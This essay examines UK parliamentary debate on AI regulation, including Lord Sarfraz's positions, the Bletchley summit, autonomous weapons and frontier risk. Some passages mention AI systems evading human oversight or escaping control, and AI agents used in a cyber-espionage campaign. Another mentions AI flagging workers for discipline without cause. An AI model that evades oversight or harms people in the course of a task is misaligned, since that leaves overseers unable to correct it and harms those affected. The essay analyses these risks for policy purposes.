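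The strongest official support for a central body came three months later, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It heard of AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It recommended an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights.

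The committee's most important argument is that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, even though those organisations are often less able to identify or prevent harm. This exposes a weakness in regulating AI at the point of use. The retailer rejects the applicant, but its supplier chose the training data and may be the only party able to correct the software. A regulator with powers over only the retailer cannot act against the supplier that made the mistake.

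### Where Lord Sarfraz fits

Lord Sarfraz did not speak in the June 2026 debate either, and he has no recorded position on Lord Holmes's bill. His interventions on the Online Safety Bill in 2023 are only partly comparable.

Lord Sarfraz's support for binding duties put him closer to Lord Holmes than to the ministers who wanted to wait to legislate. His remark that the immersive technology industry wanted guidance resembles Lord Browne's argument that companies benefit from clear signals. Amendment 125 would have worked through Ofcom, which fits Baroness Stowell and Lord Harper's preference for existing regulators.

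The three peers closest to him on that amendment have since gone further. Baroness Kidron, who signed it, called herself "a fan" of Lord Holmes's bill. Baroness Finlay, the other signatory, said in the second reading debate that Britain would need a light-touch regulator across many fields. Baroness Harding, who moved the amendment, said in June 2026 that individual regulators could not settle the moral and social questions alone, and asked for a national commission like the one that examined human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Sarfraz may or may not share any of these views.

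## Frontier AI, the Bletchley Park summit and weapons

A person can support light rules for ordinary AI and still want firm limits on its most dangerous uses. This works well when the law can name the dangerous use in advance, as with nuclear weapons. It is harder with a general-purpose model, because a start-up and a criminal can use the same one.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Frontier risk is the risk of serious harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. In the Lords debate of 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Clement-Jones cited a large cyber-espionage campaign run with AI agents, which the American AI company Anthropic had detected in September 2025.

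An accident happens when a system fails while people are using it as intended. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 7 September, a general said that if every tank in the training pictures is against a dark green European background, the system may do badly at finding tanks in a desert.

Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned that AI systems might evade human oversight, and his warning prompted the January debate.

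Sector regulators are best suited to preventing accidents. A medicines regulator can check whether diagnostic software works on the patients who will depend on it, but it has no power over a hacker. A developer could also lose control of a model before any hospital or bank had bought it.

### What the summit produced

Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with a smaller group of governments that states should help test new models before and after release. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute to do this testing for Britain.

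Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Lord Clement-Jones complained that the new name muddled "two distinct concepts". Security usually means protection against hostile people, whereas safety also covers accidents and loss of control. According to Hansard, Lord Leong said for the government in January 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its findings were improving real safeguards. It was also distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control.

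None of this is regulation, because it creates no legal duties and gives nobody the power to enforce any. The declaration bound no company. The developers volunteered for testing and could withdraw. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model, it could not delay the release. Cooperation has produced useful tests, but it is least dependable when a company is racing a competitor and the test results are bad.

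The summit also left out defence. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, had told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that it would. Lord Sarfraz has no recorded statement on the summit or on frontier risk.

### Lord Sarfraz on weapons

Lord Sarfraz spoke on "AI and the Battlefield of the Future" on 20 March 2024 at AI UK, an event held by the Alan Turing Institute. According to the one-sentence summary in the notice from Lord Sarfraz (2024), he discussed international collaboration ("including the prohibition of AI in nuclear command"), the need for a clear definition of autonomous weapon systems, and maintaining human control.

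This is his only known position on weapons, and the evidence for it is thin. The word "need" suggests that he argued for a definition. The wording on nuclear command is less clear, since he could have discussed a prohibition without supporting it. All three points also match recommendations by the weapons committee on which he had sat, so he may partly have been presenting its report. He probably still agreed with them. If so, he disagreed with ministers of his own party, who had refused a month earlier to adopt a definition or to rule AI out of nuclear command altogether. His position on weapons does not contradict his views on civilian AI, because he had not called for light rules there.

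Lord Sarfraz asked more practical questions as a member of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that on 20 April 2023 a former military intelligence officer told members to fear the intelligence of future systems more than the bombs. Lord Sarfraz declared his business interests, then asked where inaccurate and biased data might enter weapon systems and whether anyone audited the data. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, doubted that an audit would work, because people disagree about what fair data is and war rewards surprise.

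Lord Sarfraz also asked whether the armed forces risked becoming locked in to a few large technology suppliers. Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American data company, said open standards would let customers move between systems. Nearly three years later Baroness Kidron raised the same worry, citing Palantir. The Ministry of Defence had just given the company a £240 million contract for help with operational decisions, and she thought Britain was losing the ability to change suppliers. Lord Sarfraz's questions show what interested him, but he did not say what rules he wanted.

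### What the committee wanted and the government refused

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* lists its key recommendations, which Lord Lisvane explained to the Lords the following April. It wanted the government to:

- lead international work on rules for autonomous weapons, and on a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications;
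- adopt a working definition of autonomous weapon systems;
- ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life;
- reform military procurement, which was weak on software and data.

Members of the committee did not all hold its conclusions equally firmly. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member, told the House that he supported the passage on international humanitarian law less than he perhaps should, "having signed up to the committee report". Lord Sarfraz did not speak in that debate, so it provides no further evidence of his own view.

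Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), called the report "hardly radical in its conclusions", which is fair, although the group campaigns against armed drones. Ministers still rejected much of it in their response, which came out on 21 February 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024). They accepted that people must keep meaningful control and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They rejected a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a new international agreement on them. They promised human political control of nuclear weapons but would not exclude AI.

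The Earl of Minto, the defence minister, defended these decisions in the April debate. According to Parallel Parliament, he argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and that hostile states could use a definition to restrict responsible countries' research. He said a new agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". Lord Browne of Ladyton, who had also sat on the committee, cited the opposite concern from one of its witnesses, that without a clear definition unscrupulous states could build such weapons and never call them autonomous.

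Whether the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Once the crew has switched it on, it can identify an incoming missile and fire at it without another order. It appears to fit the American definition Cartlidge had read to the committee, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own after a person has switched it on. Cartlidge said Phalanx was not *fully* autonomous, because people set its limits and decide when to turn it on. He assured members that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

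Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, then asked about a swarm of defensive drones that a person releases but that choose their own targets. Cartlidge thought this was arguably acceptable if the drones had tight limits and were not fully autonomous, but whether they were fully autonomous was the question. Parliament cannot easily check an assurance about "fully autonomous" weapons when ministers will not define the term.

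The defence policy, much like the white paper on civilian AI, relied on existing law and broad principles and avoided new binding rules. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in May 2023 that Britain was broadly on the "light-regulation side" of the weapons debate, with a lighter approach than the EU.

Ministers did have a serious practical argument. Earl Attlee, a Conservative, pointed out that jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, so an army fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose targets or lose the use of them. States might therefore abandon human control in a war. He also gave a good reason to require that control. If an enemy battalion had parked its vehicles in the open and sat down around campfires, a competent officer would see that it had given up, but a drone might attack.

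Peers disagreed in April 2024 about whether other countries would accept common rules. Lord Hamilton was certain that nothing would come of efforts to tighten humanitarian law. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones was more hopeful because the UN had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, with British support. He accepted that an agreement to limit such weapons was still elusive.

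### Extinction and other worries

Lord Ravensdale opened the July 2023 debate on advanced AI by applying an argument about climate change to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every area. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that the worst possible outcomes of climate change justify heavy spending now, even if they are improbable. Parallel Parliament shows that Lord Ravensdale also wanted the white paper's five principles put on a statutory footing, so his concern about extreme risks led him to support rules for ordinary AI as well.

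Baroness Stowell, who spoke next, warned that "scaremongering about the future" could distract Parliament from present opportunities and risks. She was equally suspicious of technology companies' rosy promises, and thought it convenient for them that so few people understood the technology. Distraction matters because Parliament's time is limited. But her argument was about priorities and is not evidence that the extreme risks are small.

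Lord Fairfax went much further in January 2026. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to seek an international ban. He thought there might be only five years to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there were fewer. Lord Fairfax told peers that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Such figures are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to calculate them from, but a ban could be justified at a much lower probability.

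Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. She was more worried about dependence on systems that can fail. A power cut in Berlin that week had left 45,000 households without electricity, many for days. An AI flood warning is useless if the power or data connection goes down. Baroness Kidron thought AI would escape control because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could intervene in time. Addressing their concerns would require backup systems and the ability to change suppliers, which a ban on superintelligence would not provide.

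Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the Conservative opposition, wanted an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. He said that without one, regulation would always lag behind the technology. His argument was reasonable, but his own party's defence ministers had rejected much the same argument about autonomous weapons two years earlier.

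### An AI adviser on nuclear launch

A prime minister could use an AI system that analyses early-warning data to help judge whether a nuclear attack has begun. Lord Lisvane accepted that AI could improve detection and help analysts compare intelligence. But an enemy might hack the system or corrupt its training data, and leaders might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. AI could also leave them less time to decide.

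The system would satisfy the government's policy, because a person would still make the decision, but it would fall under the ban the committee wanted. The committee's position is safer, because formal control offers little protection if a frightened leader has only minutes to question a machine's high-confidence assessment. Payne had warned the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough thought. However, the ban could also rule out software that catches a false alarm.

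The ban would be compatible with light rules elsewhere, because it covers a narrow use that only a few governments control. A company selling accounting software, for example, would have nothing new to comply with.

### A model for start-ups and attackers

A start-up can use a general model to find security flaws in its own product, and an attacker can use the same model to find flaws in a hospital's computers. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a former chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, gave the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee a similar example in June 2023. He said that software that recognises your friends in photographs can also pick out people as targets. He thought this was very hard to regulate at the level of the algorithm, and saw more promise in rules on data and in trials like those for medicines.

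Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, wanted to keep civilian AI rules separate from arms control, because the checks needed for weapons would dominate the work of any shared regulator. That separation makes more sense for missiles than for a general model, which is a civilian product until someone misuses it. Lord Lisvane said that a plutonium plant can be seen from space, but someone could develop AI for sinister purposes "in a garage in Wimbledon".

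A rule about use does little to stop an attacker who has decided to hack a hospital, which is already a crime. A firm limit would have to apply to the developer, through compulsory testing and safeguards before a model is released. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, suggested applying limits even earlier, to the advanced chips and data centres that the largest models need, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. The start-up could remain lightly regulated, though it might wait longer for new models, and their safeguards might block some legitimate security work. These controls would have to be in place before a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

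Light rules and firm limits are therefore compatible here too, but only if the government stops treating the point of use as the main place to regulate AI. Lord Leong had promised urgent binding regulation when Labour was in opposition, but in January 2026 he said most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass", and Lord Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.
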